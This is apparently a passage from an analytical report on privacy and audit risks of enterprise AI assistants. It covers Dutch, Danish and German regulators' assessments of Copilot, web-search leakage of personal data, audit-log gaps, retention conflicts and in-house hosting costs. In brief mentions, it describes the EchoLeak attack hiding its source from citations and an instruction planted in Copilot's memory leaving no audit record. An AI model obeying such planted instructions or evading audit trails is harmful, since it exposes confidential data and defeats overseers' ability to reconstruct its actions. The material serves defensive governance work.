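The first medium risk is that Copilot's answers may contain wrong or incomplete information about people. Part of the dispute is about a filter that stops Copilot from judging employees from their workplace messages. Microsoft presents the filter as a protection, while Privacy Company wanted more information about it and a way to adjust it or turn it off. Both positions are reasonable, because a filter that prevents an unfair judgement can also leave out information readers need without their knowing.

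The second medium risk is that Microsoft keeps metadata about people's use of the service for 18 months, under pseudonyms instead of names. Privacy Company calls this excessive. Microsoft's Dutch public-sector lead disagrees in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026). He writes that the data contains no customer content and that Microsoft uses it to keep its services secure and working, but he doesn't explain why Microsoft needs to keep it for 18 months.

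Kimmijser also reports that SURF and SLM Rijk repeated the assessment in May 2026, still found the two medium risks and left their advice unchanged. This is mildly good news for Microsoft, because Privacy Company had warned in September 2025 that the risks could return to high if Microsoft did too little. However, Microsoft is an interested party, and it does not say in its post whether institutions should still block Bing.

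### Denmark's reliance on instructions

Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It reached a more favourable conclusion. They assessed Copilot for general internal work, an internal support chat and help with citizens' cases, and found that public bodies could lawfully use it for all three, with a low to medium overall risk once safeguards were in place. Each body still has to complete the assessment for its own work.

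They treated web search as a separate risk because a query could disclose personal data to Microsoft and send it outside Europe. Before accounting for safeguards, they rated this risk medium for the two internal uses and high for citizens' cases, where a disclosure could affect someone's credit or job. Their safeguards are internal rules, training, log checks, regular evaluation and a two-month pilot with selected staff. Employees may not use web search to process personal data from case files.

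I think this relies too much on employees. The agencies reason that civil servants already know not to type personal details into a search engine, and that Copilot shortens the prompt before it searches. But Copilot writes the query and can add details the employee never typed, as it does with the manager's name in Microsoft's example. An employee who follows the training perfectly could still cause a disclosure. SURF's advice to block Bing doesn't require anyone to predict what Copilot will write.

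The log checks would help, because an administrator can read the exact queries. They would find a disclosure after it had happened.

### Germany's guidance on retrieval

Germany's data protection authorities (DSK) consider retrieval-augmented generation in general, rather than a particular product, in *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025). They write that an organisation using outside sources must check that it may lawfully use them and that the data is suitable and accurate. They conclude that adding a web search does not normally meet these requirements.

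This objection concerns the information an assistant takes in from the web, whereas the Danish agencies worried about the information it sends out. Removing names from queries or searching a cached copy of the web would therefore do little to satisfy the German authorities, since a cached page can contain the same false claims about people. A company could better address their objection by using a fixed collection of outside sources that somebody has checked.

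The authorities are much more positive about private retrieval. A company can correct or delete a document and its entry in the search index far more easily than it can remove a fact from a trained model. It can also control who reaches each part of the index, which nobody can do inside the model. However, if the model was trained unlawfully, adding retrieval does not make that training lawful.

DSK's approach to access is stricter than permission inheritance. Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, an organisation may not reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for. DSK concludes that employees who use a retrieval system for several purposes need a separate role for each, and must have the right one before they search. Suppose an HR manager handles both recruitment and sickness absence, and may open the files for each, but not for the same task.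 An assistant that inherits all her permissions could bring an applicant's old medical note into a hiring decision.

Existing products may not be able to make this distinction. Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It were unsure whether sensitivity labels could limit Copilot to different files depending on the kind of case an employee was working on. A company could give the HR manager two accounts, which would be tedious but would work with ordinary access control lists.

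The German guidance assumes that the organisation runs the whole system on its own premises. It covers systems with a vector database, an index that searches by meaning, and leaves out those that query each source through an interface, as many live connectors do. Its principles should still apply to a hosted assistant with live connectors, but a company that uses one can't treat the guidance as a checklist.

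### Reconstructing an answer

Suppose Fabrikam's shareholders complain a year after the deal, and an auditor wants to know what Ana's assistant told her and why. In *AGL-1*, Sure (2026) proposes a minimum record for each retrieval, made up of the search query, the identity of the user or agent, the decision to allow or refuse access and the reason for it, and the identifiers and versions of the sources. The list is an independent researcher's proposal, but I think it's sensible. If the assistant also searches the web, the auditor would also need the prompt, the answer and the exact web queries.

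The table compares this list with what Microsoft and the two Danish agencies say about Copilot's records.

| What the auditor asks | Record needed | Copilot's records |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | User or agent | User's interactions are in an audit log |
| What did they ask, and what came back? | Prompt and answer | Stored and searchable by administrators |
| Which files shaped the answer? | File identifiers and versions | Information about the data used; no mention of versions |
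| What went to the web? | Exact queries | Logged for administrators |
| Why was each file allowed or refused? | Permission decision and reason | Not mentioned |

If Ana asked in April and the deal team revised the valuation in May, a record that names the file but not the version would lead the auditor to the wrong figure. Microsoft told the Danish agencies at a 2024 workshop that Copilot couldn't take files' metadata into account when choosing what to use, which left it unclear how Copilot picked between several slightly different copies. An auditor who finds three valuations in the folder may therefore be unable to tell which one Ana's answer came from.

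The permission record is also hard to recreate later. An auditor can look up who can open the folder today, but Ana may have changed jobs since then and HR may have corrected the list. Without a record of that day's access decision, the auditor would have to piece together old group memberships.

Citations can't fill these gaps. The Danish agencies could not establish whether Copilot cites every source it uses or only those it rates most relevant. An attack can also keep its source out of the citations, as EchoLeak did. Or it can plant an instruction in Copilot's memory, and as of April 2026 changes to that memory left no audit record.

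OpenAI offers eligible ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu customers a Compliance Platform with records of conversations and supported app events. An administrator has to configure it first, so a company that hasn't done this before an incident may have no records to examine.

### How long to keep the records

Different parts of the same exchange are kept for different periods. Ana can see Copilot's web queries for only 24 hours, while administrators can search them for longer. Microsoft doesn't specify how long in its documentation on web search, so a company should check its own audit settings. The customer's retention policies determine how long prompts and answers are kept, and Microsoft keeps the diagnostic metadata for up to 18 months.

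Auditors want logs kept for a long time, but data protection law is a reason to delete them sooner. Osborne Clarke's *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025) lists "minimizing logging" as a way to reduce privacy risks. A full log of the deal team's conversations would also be a very attractive target, because it would put the valuation, the bid strategy and everyone's questions in one place, outside the folder that protects the original files.

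A company can ease this conflict by recording less text. If SharePoint keeps old versions of the valuation, the log needs only the file's identifier and version number, and an auditor with the right access can open the file. The company still has to store the prompt and answer, because nobody can regenerate them reliably. It could keep those for as long as a dispute over the deal is likely and delete routine questions much sooner.

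The records also show only what Copilot sent to Bing, so the company has to trust Microsoft about what happened next.

### Running the assistant in-house

A company that doesn't want to depend on that trust can run the model and the search index on its own computers, so personal data doesn't have to go to an online provider. DSK points out that retrieval makes this easier. The documents supply the facts, so the model doesn't need to store as many and the company can consider smaller models.

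Hosting in-house also reduces exposure to foreign governments. When the Danish agencies assessed support data, they considered the risk that authorities outside the EU might demand or intercept it. They thought this unlikely, partly because Microsoft told them it had never given an EU public body's personal data to law enforcement outside the EU, but they said the consequences could be very serious if the data were sensitive. A contract with Microsoft can't remove that risk, because a court can order a supplier to hand over data regardless of what it has promised its customer.

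Unlike Copilot's customers, a company that controls the software can put a name filter in front of the web search, or train the model to write less revealing queries, as Gurung and colleagues did with small open models.

The company's internet provider can still see which sites an in-house assistant visits. To avoid this, the company could build a private index of public documents, such as company filings, statutes and trade news, and have the assistant search that instead. Fetching only Fabrikam's filings would reveal the company's interest in Fabrikam, so it should download broadly, for example by fetching the filings of every listed company in the industry each night. Anyone watching the downloads then couldn't tell which company's filings Ana later read. The index would still lack any documents the company hadn't thought to collect.

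The cost depends heavily on the number of users. Let *F* be the yearly fixed cost of hardware and staff, and *s* the yearly saving per user from not paying for a hosted assistant, after the in-house system's own running costs. In-house hosting pays for itself above

F ÷ s users.

With invented figures of $600,000 for *F* and $300 for *s*, the company would need 2,000 users to break even. For a deal team of 12, *F* would come to $50,000 per person. That seems very high for software but might be small compared with the cost of a leaked bid. The teams with the strongest case for in-house hosting are often small, so they have to justify it by the damage it prevents.

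That sum doesn't include all the work involved. Microsoft repairs flaws such as EchoLeak on its own servers, but a company that runs its own assistant has to find flaws itself, or hear about them in time, and install the repairs. It also has to keep the permissions in its index up to date and still correct overshared files.

A company that hosts its own model also gives up some quality, though perhaps less than many buyers expect. Gemma4-31B-IT, which a company can run itself, did best among the untrained models that Gurung and colleagues tested, but they didn't compare it with Copilot or ChatGPT. A company should test a candidate on its own questions before it buys the hardware, because if the in-house assistant is much worse, Ana may paste the valuation into a hosted one to get her work done.
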